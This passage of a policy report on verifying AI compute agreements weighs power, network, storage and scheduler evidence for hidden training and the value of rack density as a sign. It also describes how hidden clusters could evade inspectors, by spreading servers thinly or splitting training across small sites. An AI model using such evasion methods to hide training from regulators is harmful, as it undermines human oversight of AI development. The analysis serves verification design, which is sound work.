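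The property firm Knight Frank (2026) expects the market to split into very large AI campuses and smaller inference sites near cities. The smaller sites matter more here because they could occupy the kind of building where an inspector might look for hidden training. Forecasts for companies' own data centers conflict. Donnellan and colleagues expect AI to move more work to cloud services over time, while the market research firm IDC (2026) reports that most enterprises are expanding or rebuilding their own infrastructure. But IDC's evidence comes from a survey about liquid cooling, and companies interested in liquid cooling are more likely than most to be building for AI.

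Operators' plans suggest that dense racks will keep spreading. In Uptime Institute's 2026 results, 70% of facilities had plans to build or upgrade space for high-density equipment within a year. Company software was again the application operators named most often, so inference will not fill all of that space. Even if the share of facilities with a dense rack rises by only five points a year, as it did between 2025 and 2026, it will reach about a third in 2028.

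The effect of dense inference is therefore growing, while light inference changes little. For now, three-quarters of facilities have no dense racks, and the arrival of one there is still notable, though it would not be in a colocation hall that markets itself to AI customers.

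## Telling a training rack from an inference rack

An inspector who finds a new 130 kW rack can usually tell from the server labels that it holds AI chips. The labels don't show whether those chips are training a model or running one, because the most common AI racks are used for both. Evidence from the network, and from records kept over weeks or months, can help show which use is more likely.

### Why the same rack suits both

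Large models need fast links between chips for inference as well as for training. A model produces text one token at a time, and for each token the chips must read the model's parameters from memory. Reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so it limits how fast the model produces text. Splitting the parameters across more chips gives each chip less to read, so the next token arrives sooner.

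Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a proposal for verifying what AI data centers do, gives the example of a model with 6 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, on a GB200 rack. Each of the rack's 72 chips holds about 83 gigabytes of the 6-terabyte model, and the rack can read the whole model about 90 times a second. Each pass produces one token each for more than a thousand users, or roughly 100,000 tokens a second in total. With half as many chips, each would have twice as much to read, so users would wait about twice as long per token. The model would also nearly fill the chips' memory, leaving little room for the users' conversations.

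The chips must combine partial results at every layer of the model before the next layer can start. At 90 tokens a second, a model with 50 layers needs at least 4,500 of these exchanges a second. The scale-up links inside the rack make that rate practical.

Nvidia tests the same racks for training and inference. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks*, a page of results from an industry speed test, lists a 2026 training run on 8,192 chips in GB200 racks, enough to fill at least 114 racks. For inference, Nvidia linked four GB300 racks and produced 2.5 million tokens per second. The Vera Rubin rack entered the inference test in September 2026 and was up to 3.7 times as fast as the GB300. Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice president, told journalists that the chips in the Vera Rubin family would "power every phase of AI", according to CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU*.

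Inference often needs less power than training on the same hardware. In its own inference tests, Nvidia used power-management software to cut the power set aside for a GB200 rack from 125 kW to 90 kW without losing output. It expects sites that mainly train to average more power per rack than sites that mainly run inference. But a reading of 90 kW is only weak evidence of inference, since a training job that often waits for data could average the same.

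### Racks built only for inference

Some dense racks are designed only to run models. Qualcomm (2025) announced its AI200 and AI250 racks at 160 kW each. Qualcomm's *AI250* now lists 56 cards and 140 kW, slightly more than a GB200 rack draws.

Nvidia has one too, the Groq 3 LPX, with 256 chips and 640 terabytes per second of link bandwidth inside the rack. It was in full production by August 2026. It is fully liquid-cooled, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX*, but Nvidia's product page doesn't list its power draw.

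A label from one of these racks is good evidence that the chips inside aren't updating a large model's parameters. It is weaker evidence about the other racks in the room, because Nvidia designed the LPX to work alongside Vera Rubin racks, which can train models.

### Links between racks

Racks that train together exchange updates over the scale-out network. A GB200 rack has 72 connections to that network, which can carry a total of 28,800 gigabits per second.

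A rack that runs a model for customers mostly exchanges text with them. Lucid Computing estimates that its example rack would receive 5–6 megabytes of text per second at full speed, or 30–60 megabytes if users sent many images. A connection of 1 gigabit per second would be enough to serve those users, and the rack's scale-out links can carry almost 29,000 times as much.

An inspector can count the fibre cables that leave a rack and trace them to a switch. The switch's counters are better evidence, because they record how much data passed through each port. Heavy traffic that rises and falls together across many racks for weeks is probably the best sign of large-scale training that an inspector can get without access to the chips.

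The cables alone are weak evidence of training. Nvidia sells the Vera Rubin rack with fast scale-out networking and markets it for running AI agents, so a buyer who only wants inference may get the same connections. Some inference also uses these connections. Nvidia's four-rack inference test ran over InfiniBand, a type of network common in training clusters. Nvidia's Dynamo software has some chips process the user's prompt and others generate the answer, and the first group has to send its intermediate results to the second.

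The LPX, which can't train models, is an even clearer exception. Each rack holds only 128 gigabytes of its fastest memory, so a large model may need several racks in a row. StorageReview calculates that an LPX rack can send about 14.3 terabytes per second to its neighbours, about four times the 3.6 terabytes per second that a GB200 rack can send over its scale-out links.

Network evidence also can't identify training that fits in one rack. A single GB200 rack running at 40% of its top 16-bit speed would reach 10²⁴ operations, the strictest proposed threshold for a ban, in just over five months without sending any updates to another rack.

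### Storage and power over time

Training needs more memory and storage than inference for the same model. Lucid Computing counts 8 to 16 bytes per parameter for training and one byte for running the finished model, so a trillion-parameter model needs 8 to 16 terabytes for training and 1 terabyte for inference. Training software regularly saves most of this data in a checkpoint so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. An inspector can look for these checkpoints in the storage system's logs, where they appear as bursts of several terabytes written at regular intervals. An inference rack mainly reads from storage, when it loads a model.

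Total storage capacity is a much weaker sign. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. At about four bytes per token, that text would fit in a single storage server, at 95 terabytes. Regular writes can also be unreliable as a sign. An inference rack can produce them when Dynamo moves data about users' conversations to cheaper storage, and a fine-tuning job that changes only a small part of a model may save very small files.

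Conventional training keeps its chips busy day and night, while demand for inference tends to rise and fall with its users' day. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined a 24-hour record of requests to Microsoft's AI services, in which the busiest minute had 1.7 times as many requests as the average minute. The paper also describes a test that replayed another company's traffic on eight chips, which used only 18.9% of their computing capacity on average. That test used a small model, so the figure may not apply to a 72-chip rack.

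The contrast reverses over longer periods. Loizeau (2025), in *The rise of AI is reshaping data-centre infrastructure and site deployment strategy*, notes that training comes in planned episodes, whereas inference is constant and grows with the number of users. A rack that runs at full power for seven weeks and then sits idle for three looks more like it is training a model than serving a chatbot.

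An inspector needs several weeks of power readings, taken at least every few minutes. A clear daily cycle is good evidence that inference makes up at least part of the load. Steady power use is weaker evidence of training, because a company might run inference around the clock to process documents overnight or serve customers in every time zone.

Power fluctuations that last less than a second are becoming less useful for telling training from inference. The LPX schedules its computation in advance and uses the schedule to smooth its power draw, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026). The smoothing reduces sudden voltage drops by 60%, but it would probably not hide a daily cycle in power draw.

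### Customers and cluster size

A city-centre location points slightly towards inference. It is easy to check, but it is the weakest of these signs because financial firms in New York also train models in city-centre buildings.

Evidence that a company has customers is more useful than the rack's distance from potential customers. A company that runs a model for others should have contracts, invoices and logs of requests, and the number of tokens in those logs should roughly match what the rack can produce. Internet traffic is a poor substitute for these records because a rack running inference can send out very little data. Lucid Computing's example rack would send only 1–2 megabytes per second at full speed, about as much as one 4K video stream. Even genuine logs can't rule out training if the company could train models when the rack isn't serving customers.

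The number of racks working on one job is a stronger sign. Reflection used 6,144 chips for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. At 72 chips per rack, they would need 86 racks. Inference rarely needs that many chips for one copy of a model. A large inference service can also use thousands of chips, as Gao and colleagues point out, but these usually run many separate copies. The logs of the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, show which racks worked on the same job.

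In most commercial buildings, an inspector will find only one or two AI racks, which are too few to train a leading model. Lucid Computing uses 10²⁷ operations as an example of such a training run, and one GB200 rack running at 40% of its top 8-bit speed would need about 220 years to complete it. But one rack could easily fine-tune an existing model, because fine-tuning can take as little as one server.

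### How reinforcement learning mixes the two

All these signs assume that training and inference are separate activities. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task, and most of the work of training it *is* inference. Developers now rely on this method to teach models to reason and to act as agents. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe it as a loop:

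1. The model receives a batch of tasks, such as maths problems, and generates several answers to each.
2. A program or another model scores the answers.
3. The training software changes the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.
4. The chips that generate answers receive the new parameters, and the loop starts again.

Suppose that the model writes eight answers to a problem. Two are right and score 1, and six are wrong and score 0. A common method compares each score with the group's average, which is 0.25, and divides the difference by the standard deviation, about 0.43:

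Right answer: (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43 ≈ +1.7

Wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43 ≈ −0.6

The update then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This is one reason reinforcement learning needs so many answers.

Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier studies in which generating answers took roughly 70%, 85% and more than 90% of the time in each round of reinforcement learning. In their own tests it took 49%, or 58% when the model reasoned for longer. Reflection ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 GB300 chips for four weeks and divided the work between them, with 3.9 to 5.4 chips generating answers for every chip that updated the model. By chip count, 80–84% of the computing was inference.

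The chips that generate answers for training run the same software that companies use to serve customers, and they don't need to be near the chips that update the model. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained on answers from different kinds of machines in different places, connected by unreliable networks. In *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the answers come from a pool of standard inference servers that can span several clusters.

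A rack in an office building, even an inference-only one, could therefore contribute to a training run without changing any of the model's parameters. Whether this counts as training would depend on how an agreement defined training, and a rule that covered only the chips that update the model would miss most of the computing.

Reinforcement learning still differs from ordinary inference in how often the generating chips need new parameters. A company may serve customers with the same parameters for weeks, but in reinforcement learning the chips need new ones after every update or every few updates. Gao and colleagues found that sending a model to another cluster could take up to 145 seconds, even over a fast network. They cut this to under 20 seconds on a much slower connection by sending only the parameters that had changed, typically fewer than 5% of the total. An inspector with access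 to network records could look for large transfers into the rack that recur throughout the day. However, if the same chips generate the answers and update the model, these transfers may not leave the rack.

### One rack, several uses in a day

Several recent systems switch chips between training and inference automatically. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system in which every chip alternates between an "infer" state and a "train" state. *ModelLess* (2026) presents software that lends chips from a live customer-facing service to other work, including answer generation for reinforcement learning, and wakes a model in seconds.

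Gao and colleagues keep two models on the same chip, one for customers and one for reinforcement learning. Customers' requests come first, and the reinforcement learning model uses whatever capacity is left. In tests with up to 64 customer-serving chips, this made training 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast as in systems with a fixed set of chips.

Companies have a good reason to adopt such systems, because they buy enough hardware for peak demand and much of it is idle the rest of the time. An inspector who visited at noon would see real users and a plausible inference load, even if the rack helped train a model every night.

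A power reading therefore reflects the hardware and how busy it is, but not what it is being used for. Scheduler logs covering several weeks are more informative, but the operator controls them. Measurements on the chips themselves can work much better. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used them to distinguish training from other work with 98.2% accuracy in tests on nine chip models.

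### Proposals to limit the links

Some researchers would rather make large-scale training impractical on inference hardware than try to recognise it. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* discusses simple ways to do this, such as unplugging the fast cables between racks or limiting how much data they carry.

Lucid Computing's more detailed plan would divide a data center into groups of chips, each just large enough to run today's largest models. In its example, each group is one GB200 rack, and a device limits the rack's external connection to 1 gigabit per second. A router would send each user's request to a randomly chosen rack, which makes it hard for racks to pass work to one another. Cameras and inspections would guard against hidden cables.

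These limits would barely affect inference if the traffic estimates are right. But Lucid Computing estimates that training a model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times as many as in the earlier example, would take at least 350 times as long. The training data in memory would fill 36 to 71 racks, which would have to exchange intermediate results over the restricted connections.

That estimate is probably too high by a factor of two. It assumes that a GB200 rack can perform 720 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits, but the rack reaches only 360 unless it can skip some of the multiplications. Slower chips lose less from a slow network, so the slowdown would be at least about 175 times. A three-month training run would still take more than 40 years. The result depends heavily on the network limit, and at 10 gigabits per second the slowdown would be only about 17 times. Lucid Computing used an AI model to produce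 the analysis and has not yet built and tested the system.

The main objection is that reinforcement learning needs much less communication than pretraining. Most of its computing goes into generating answers, which a rack can do over a slow connection. The limits would delay each delivery of new parameters. At 1 gigabit per second, a trillion parameters stored at one byte each would take over two hours to arrive. But *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that restricting communication alone might barely slow this kind of training. It also argues for stricter checks, such as recomputing a sample of a rack's outputs to confirm that they came from the declared model.

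Lucid Computing acknowledges that its plan doesn't cover fine-tuning, reinforcement learning within one rack, or any model small enough to train there. Those are the kinds of training that one or two racks in a commercial building could do.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes devices that could check such work more directly. Some would intercept the data that chips exchange and compare it with what the operator declared. Others would measure power to check that the declared work accounts for all the computing. Many of these devices don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested. Like limits on links, they would go into data centers that inspectors already know about, so they couldn't show what an undeclared rack was doing before inspectors found it.

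## Why a low reading does not rule training out

A building can hold a large AI cluster even if no rack reaches 30 kW. The installer decides how many servers go in each rack, and a rack with only one or two AI servers draws close to the same power as a rack of ordinary equipment. Most owners who spread servers out this way do it because their halls can't cool denser racks, not to hide anything.

### One or two servers per rack

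Most existing enterprise data centers were designed for steady, low-density loads, according to *Retrofit & Modernization Strategies*, a guide from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers. Nvidia tells customers that two H100 servers are the practical maximum for an air-cooled rack unless the hall was designed for much more power and cooling.

Nvidia's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* shows how a customer can arrange the same 32 servers, which contain 256 H100s, at three densities.

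| Servers per rack | Racks needed | Rated power per rack | Total rated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 40.8 kW | 326.4 kW |
| 2 | 16 | 20.4 kW | 326.4 kW |
| 1 | 32 | 10.2 kW | 326.4 kW |

With one server per rack, as in the imaginary tenant's case, the average reading would stay below 8 kW. An inspector would learn more by looking inside the racks than from the average reading. A row of racks that each hold one large server and a lot of empty space, with cables running to the same few switches, would be worth a closer look whatever the power reading.

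Newer servers are harder to spread this thinly. Nvidia's B300 servers, which came between the H100 and Rubin generations, draw about 14 kW each, based on Nvidia's figure of 56 kW for a rack of four. A rack could hold two of them and stay under 30 kW, but only one eight-chip Rubin server.

Low density hasn't prevented large-scale training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta training a model with 405 billion parameters on up to 16,384 H100s, with only two eight-chip servers in each rack. If Meta's servers draw about as much as Nvidia's, each rack was rated at roughly 20 kW. The run took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, 38 times the limit in the strictest proposed ban, yet probably none of its thousand or so AI racks would count as dense. The site as a whole would still have been easy to find, because that many H100s need about 21 megawatts before cooling.

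Leading developers have since moved to denser racks, such as the 72-chip ones in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. A low-density AI cluster is now more likely to use older hardware or be in an older hall.

### What spreading costs

The most obvious drawback of spreading servers across more racks is the extra floor space. Moving from four H100 servers per rack to one adds 24 racks, which take up about 110 square metres at the spacing in eco's guide. That space is expensive in a rented hall, but it may cost a company very little if its own server room is half empty.

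The savings from packing racks more tightly are also limited. Uptime Institute's *Lower density brings server efficiency and cooling gains* (2026) puts the point of diminishing returns at around 20–25 kW per rack. Up to that density, tighter packing allows smaller halls, shorter cables and less power equipment, but beyond it the space savings become marginal and the equipment for power and cooling costs more. Support for liquid cooling adds roughly 5–10% to the construction cost of a new data center, and more in an existing one.

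Low density also gives the operator more time to respond if the cooling fails. In a hall of racks below 10 kW, servers take several minutes, and sometimes tens of minutes, to get too hot. Liquid-cooled chips usually tolerate only a few seconds without circulation, so their pumps need backup power. The note is mainly about ordinary servers, but an owner of AI servers has the same reasons to keep racks at or below 20 kW.

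Cable length limits how far apart the racks can be. Nvidia's H100 design allows InfiniBand cables of up to 50 metres, and Nvidia warns that longer routes could slow the cluster down. However, an extra 20 metres of fibre adds only about 0.1 microseconds of delay, while messages crossing Meta's network could take tens of microseconds.

Another reason that spreading H100 servers across racks slows training only slightly is that their scale-up links join only the eight chips inside each server. The links work equally well with one server per rack or four. Meta's chips reached 38–43% of their top speed, about the rate assumed in the calculations above. An owner who buys eight-chip servers instead of a GB200 rack loses more speed, because the 72-chip scale-up network exists only within the rack.

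The performance lost to low rack density depends on the size of the cluster. Bizo (2025), in *AI super-densification*, estimates that tightly linked designs improve performance by "well into double-digit percentages" in systems with many thousands of chips. At more moderate sizes he expects only incremental gains, which rarely justify the extra cost. This is an analyst's judgement, not a measurement, but it suggests that low density reduces performance least in clusters of a few hundred chips, which are also the hardest to find from outside.

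### The registration threshold in kilowatts

The draft treaty mentioned earlier comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies catastrophic risks from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments register and monitor every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would cross the threshold by accident. By the draft's estimate, 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit above which it would ban training runs.

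The threshold corresponds to 20.4 kW of rated power for H100 servers (16 × 1.275 kW), but only 12–13 kW for the GB200, at 0.73 to 0.8 kW per H100-equivalent.

The answer for Vera Rubin depends on how inspectors count. The draft adds up each chip's total processing performance, which is its speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800 at either 16 or 8 bits. Rubin chips break this pattern, because most of their extra speed is in low-precision arithmetic. From the speeds that Nvidia lists, in trillions of operations per second, one Rubin chip is worth:

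At 16 bits: 4,000 × 16 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 4.0 H100-equivalents

At 8 bits: 17,500 × 8 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 8.8 H100-equivalents

A rack rated at 227 kW holds 72 of these chips, or about 3.15 kW per chip, including each chip's share of the power for the rack's other equipment. The following thresholds are based on that per-chip figure.

| Hardware | Chips at the threshold | Rated power at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
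| H100 servers | 16 | 20.4 kW |
| GB200 | 6–7 | 12–13 kW |
| Vera Rubin, counted at 16 bits | About 4 | 12.5 kW |
| Vera Rubin, counted at 8 bits | About 2 | 5.7 kW |

The draft doesn't settle which number format to use for a chip like this. Counting at 16 bits would allow an unregistered cluster of Rubin chips to do about 2.2 times as much 8-bit training as 16 H100s can, so the 8-bit count fits the treaty's purpose better. (When counting the operations in a training run, the draft takes the higher of two similar figures.)

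None of these power levels is unusual for an ordinary rack. In the Uptime Institute's 2026 survey, by Bizo and Davis, 39% of facilities had at least one rack at 20 kW or more, and about three-quarters had one at 10 kW or more. A reading of 5.7 kW would be below that of the typical rack in more than half of facilities. A rack can hold an eight-chip Rubin server, which has two to four times the threshold amount of computing, without being dense.

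The draft treaty would also count all chips in the same building as one cluster, however they are spread across racks. An owner would have to register three H100 servers even if each stood in its own 10 kW rack. The imaginary tenant's 16 H100s are exactly at the limit and would not have to be registered, but they would be with one more chip anywhere in the building, so an inspector has to count chips to apply the rule.

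Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than about 100 chips to be quite difficult to find, and they suggest that governments may eventually need to lower the threshold to 8 H100-equivalents. That would halve every figure in the table, leaving even the H100 cluster at about 10 kW.

### Training divided among small sites

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that a determined developer could split a large training run among many sites, each too small to require registration.

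The finding comes from a simulation that extrapolates from much smaller experiments. The largest published run of this kind used about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, less than half the draft treaty's limit and roughly one-eightieth of what Meta used to train its 405-billion-parameter model. Rahman considers the general conclusion robust but acknowledges substantial uncertainty about the largest runs, where the method could work better or worse than the simulation predicts.

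*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also leaves open whether such training can keep up with the leading developers. The paper warns that if it continues to scale, large training runs could become hard to detect physically within a decade. An inspector at one of these sites might find a few racks with ordinary power readings and too few chips to break any rule, and would see the violation only in the site's connection to the others.

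### The memory threshold and other ways to find chips

MIRI, where Rahman works, has responded by changing the treaty's definition of a cluster. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (MIRI, 2026) adds a second test for clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The treaty's current draft includes this test, and a cluster must be registered if it exceeds either limit.

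The rule changed because memory limits the size of the model a site can hold. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so under the original rule a site using them could hold a much larger model without exceeding the computing limit. MIRI estimates that the new test would nearly double the cost of secretly training a leading model in this way and require five times as many sites. Rahman's paper, published a month later, gives the same increase in sites but puts the extra cost at roughly 50% for a run of 10²⁵ operations.

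The memory test makes less difference for the newest hardware. A Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes, so five chips exceed the 1,280-gigabyte limit, but four already exceed the computing limit, even counted at 16 bits. The test also doesn't help anyone who relies on power readings, since 1,280 gigabytes of Rubin memory corresponds to about 14 kW. Its main benefit is that evaders need more sites, so they have to make more purchases and involve more people, which creates more opportunities for discovery.

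Governments can use a chip registry to locate hardware without any power reading. Under the draft treaty, they would list the location, type and quantity of chips in every covered cluster, with serial numbers where available, and update the list at least every 90 days. Rahman argues that registries are especially effective against training split across sites, because it is less efficient than training in one place and so needs more chips in total. But the draft requires only "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of chips that remain below the threshold. Chips that report their own location could make up for much of this weakness, but current hardware lacks the feature, and it can't be added to many chips already in use.

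Whistleblowers could reveal a hidden operation because people have to install and maintain the equipment at every site. Rahman's model for rewarding them is the American securities regulator's programme, which pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalties. The US Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports, but not for reporting unauthorised training. A programme run by one country also can't easily reach people who work for another government.

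Inspectors could then follow up on a tip or a suspicious purchase with a short-notice visit. If they find one site, they may be able to trace the others through its records and network connections. Rahman recommends coordinating visits across a suspected network, because a training run divided among several sites may continue after losing one.

MIRI concludes that these measures together make it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep such an operation secret. Rahman rates the individual measures more cautiously.

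| Measure | Effectiveness against private groups | Effectiveness against governments |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium |

These are judgements about a treaty that doesn't exist yet, from people who work at the institute that drafted it. The case is strongest against a private company, which has to buy its chips on the open market and employ staff who could report it. A government can protect its suppliers and punish informants, and Rahman doesn't expect any one of these measures to stop a determined state.

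## Deciding what a reading is worth

A density reading can raise or lower the probability that a hall hides training, and an inspector can estimate by how much. It can't settle the question, because dense racks can have innocent uses and a hidden cluster can run without them.

### One hall in 10,000

The calculation needs a base rate and a likelihood ratio. The base rate is the share of all halls that hide training. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a reading is in a hall that hides training than in one that doesn't.

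Suppose that an inspector finds a dense rack, and that:

- One data hall in 10,000 hides training that breaks an agreement. This is an assumption, because nobody knows the true figure.
- 80% of those halls have at least one dense rack. This is also an assumption.
- 24% of all other halls have one. This is the share of facilities in Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues' *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026), treating each facility as one hall.

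Likelihood ratio: 80% ÷ 24% ≈ 3.3

By Bayes' theorem, the odds after a reading are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

Odds before: 1 to 9,999

Odds after: 3.3 to 9,999, or about 1 to 3,000

Counting halls gives the same answer. Among 100,000 halls, 10 contain hidden training, and 8 of those have a dense rack. About 24,000 of the other halls also have one. An inspector who randomly picks a hall with a dense rack therefore has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding hidden training.

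Finding a dense rack in a hall more than triples the chance of hidden training there, but the chance is still very small. For a hall with no dense rack, it is about 1 in 38,000. The likelihood ratio is limited mainly by false alarms, because 24% of halls without hidden training have a dense rack. Even if every hidden cluster had one, the ratio would rise only to 4.2.

### How far to trust the three inputs

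The 24% is the most reliable of the three figures. It comes from 676 respondents, so its sampling error is about three points either way, which puts the ratio between 2.9 and 3.9. A bigger concern is that the survey may not represent the building being assessed. Many respondents work at very large sites, and if only 10% of small halls have a dense rack, the ratio for a small hall is 8.

The base rate is much less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world has 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW, so a rate of one in 10,000 would mean one to three hidden sites. Chip counts allow for many more. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay on a proposed deal between the United States and China, reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a research group, that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten put the world total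 at 20.2 million, so the missing 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips. In clusters of 1,000, they would fill about 300 sites, or 1–3% of those data centers. A dense rack would then raise the chance of hidden training to 3–9%.

That is closer to a worst case than a best guess. The missing chips could be broken or in a few large sites, and some could be in buildings that nobody counts as data centers. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" in its modeling of covert projects and reports that team members' intuitions about these projects differed.

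The base rate also depends on why the inspector is looking at the building. If a credible tip has already raised the chance of AI training to 10%, finding a dense rack raises it to about 27%. The tip doesn't change the likelihood ratio, but it makes the reading matter in practice. Density is therefore more useful for checking a building already under suspicion than for choosing which buildings to investigate.

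The 80% assumption could also fail if evaders learn which density attracts attention and spread their servers out. If only 12% of hidden clusters had a dense rack, the ratio would be 0.5, and finding a dense rack would lower the probability of hidden training.

### What more inference does to the ratio

The next table shows how rack density becomes a weaker sign of AI training as inference spreads. It keeps the first two assumptions and changes only the share of halls without AI training that have a dense rack. The first three rows use survey results, and the last two are hypothetical.

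| Other halls with a dense rack | Likelihood ratio | Chance if there is a dense rack | Chance if there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% (2023) | 5.7 | 1 in 1,750 | 1 in 43,000 |
| 19% (2025) | 4.2 | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 40,000 |
| 24% (2026) | 3.3 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 38,000 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1 in 6,250 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 80% | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

High rack density became about a fifth weaker as a sign of training between 2025 and 2026, although inference wasn't the only reason dense racks spread. A share of 50% is plausible within a few years, since 52% of the facilities in the Uptime Institute results had recently built or upgraded space for high-density equipment. That would halve the current ratio. Dense racks would be worthless as evidence only if they were as common in halls that don't train AI as in halls that do.

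High rack density was already a weak sign of training before inference spread. Even at the 2023 share, an inspector would have had to visit about 1,750 halls with dense racks to expect to find one violation. The rarity of violations weakens the sign more than the growth of inference does, at least when inspectors choose halls by density alone.

Raising the cut-off to 50 kW reduces false alarms, because only 13% of facilities have a rack at or above that level. If 80% of hidden clusters also had one, the ratio would rise to 6.2 and the chance to about 1 in 1,600. However, a full rack of H100 servers peaks at about 34 kW, so the 50 kW cut-off misses clusters built from this older hardware. If 60% of hidden clusters had a 50 kW rack, the ratio would be 4.6. If fewer than about 43% did, the 30 kW cut-off would give the better ratio.

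### From a flag rate to a number of visits

Flagging 24% of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers gives 2,400 to 7,200 sites to investigate. Server rooms in offices and schools would add to that number.

The New START nuclear arms treaty allowed the United States and Russia to each make 18 on-site inspections a year, according to the US State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance (*New START Treaty Implementation Update*, 2012). At that rate, one inspectorate would need 133 to 400 years to visit every flagged data center once. If hidden training is as rare as one hall in 10,000, a year's visits to flagged sites would have about a 0.6% chance of finding any.

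New START's inspectors also had far fewer places to check. American inspectors had only 35 Russian sites to cover, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, so they could visit each about once every two years. Visiting the flagged data centers that often would take roughly 1,200 to 3,700 visits a year.

The comparison is harsh in one respect, because a national agency inspecting companies at home could make many more than eighteen visits. Two rivals negotiated that limit for their most secret weapons. Russia suspended even these few inspections in August 2022, and the treaty was due to expire in February 2026, according to NTI's *New START Treaty*, a page from a nuclear security organisation.

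In another respect, the comparison is too generous because it assumes someone already has a reading for every rack. Getting those readings requires access to thousands of buildings. A government could order operators to report their densest rack each year, which would cost little, but an operator hiding a cluster would probably leave it out.

### The rule decides what counts as a false alarm

All these calculations assume a rule against training, so every inference rack counts as a false alarm. If the rule instead requires owners to register every AI cluster above a certain size, an owner who runs an unregistered inference cluster above that size also breaks the rule.

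Suppose that half of the halls with dense racks have AI chips in them, that all of these clusters are large enough to need registration, and that 95% of their owners comply. For every 10,000 halls:

- 2,400 have a dense rack.
- 1,200 of those have AI chips, and 1,140 of them are on the register.
- 1,260 halls have a dense rack and no registration.
- 60 of those 1,260 have AI chips and break the rule.

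A dense rack in an unregistered hall would therefore indicate a violation about one time in 21, compared with one in 3,000 under the training ban. Inspectors could also prove a violation more easily, using server labels and a chip count, without finding out what the chips were doing.

Most of the 60 violations would probably come from careless paperwork for a company chatbot. The register would still help find secret training, because it removes declared AI clusters from the list of possible sites. But this depends on honest owners registering promptly. If half of them didn't, there would be 600 such halls instead of 60, and a secret training cluster would be much harder to pick out.

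The number of chips that triggers registration also matters. Koopmanschap and Barten list three proposals that limit a cluster's speed. The draft treaty has the lowest limit, at 16 H100-equivalents. *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025) would require a licence above 10¹⁷ operations per second, or about 100 H100-equivalents. *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025) sets a limit ten times higher than that.

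| Proposal | Approximate limit in H100-equivalents | One 30 kW rack of H100s (about 29) | One GB200 rack (about 180) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | 16 | Covered | Covered |
| Miotti and colleagues | 100 | Not covered | Covered |
| Aguirre | 1,000 | Not covered | Not covered |

A single dense rack could therefore break the first rule and be legal under the third.

Baker and colleagues describe other rules that would require different checks. A cap on how much computing power an owner may have requires inspectors to search for undeclared clusters but not to check how they are used, so density could help. Checking that AI companies run the model they claim to run, and not a cheaper one, requires knowing what the chips are doing, which inspectors can't learn from density.

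### Searching for sites or tracking chips

Researchers disagree about how much effort should go into physical signs. Wasil and colleagues are relatively hopeful, listing energy monitoring among five methods a country could use without the other side's permission. They argue that the energy entering a data center gives a reasonable estimate of the computing done there. Economists have used similar reasoning to question China's official growth figures.

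Wasil and colleagues accept that an evader could mask the load or put the computers inside a power plant. They propose combining methods so that one catches what another misses. This works best when the methods have different weaknesses. Splitting a cluster among many small sites weakens energy monitoring, thermal imaging and density readings at once, so adding one of these to another helps less than adding a whistleblower programme.

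Scher and Thiergart would prioritize tracking chips over searching for data centers, for three reasons. First, the sites worth finding may be small. A large training run could use 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each, and each site would need about 6 MW, about as much as 5,500 American homes. They think a government could hide that power use, along with any unusual cooling. Second, chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate. A search for data centers would turn up many without AI chips, including some that run secret government networks. Third, fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips, so new chips are easier to track from the start.

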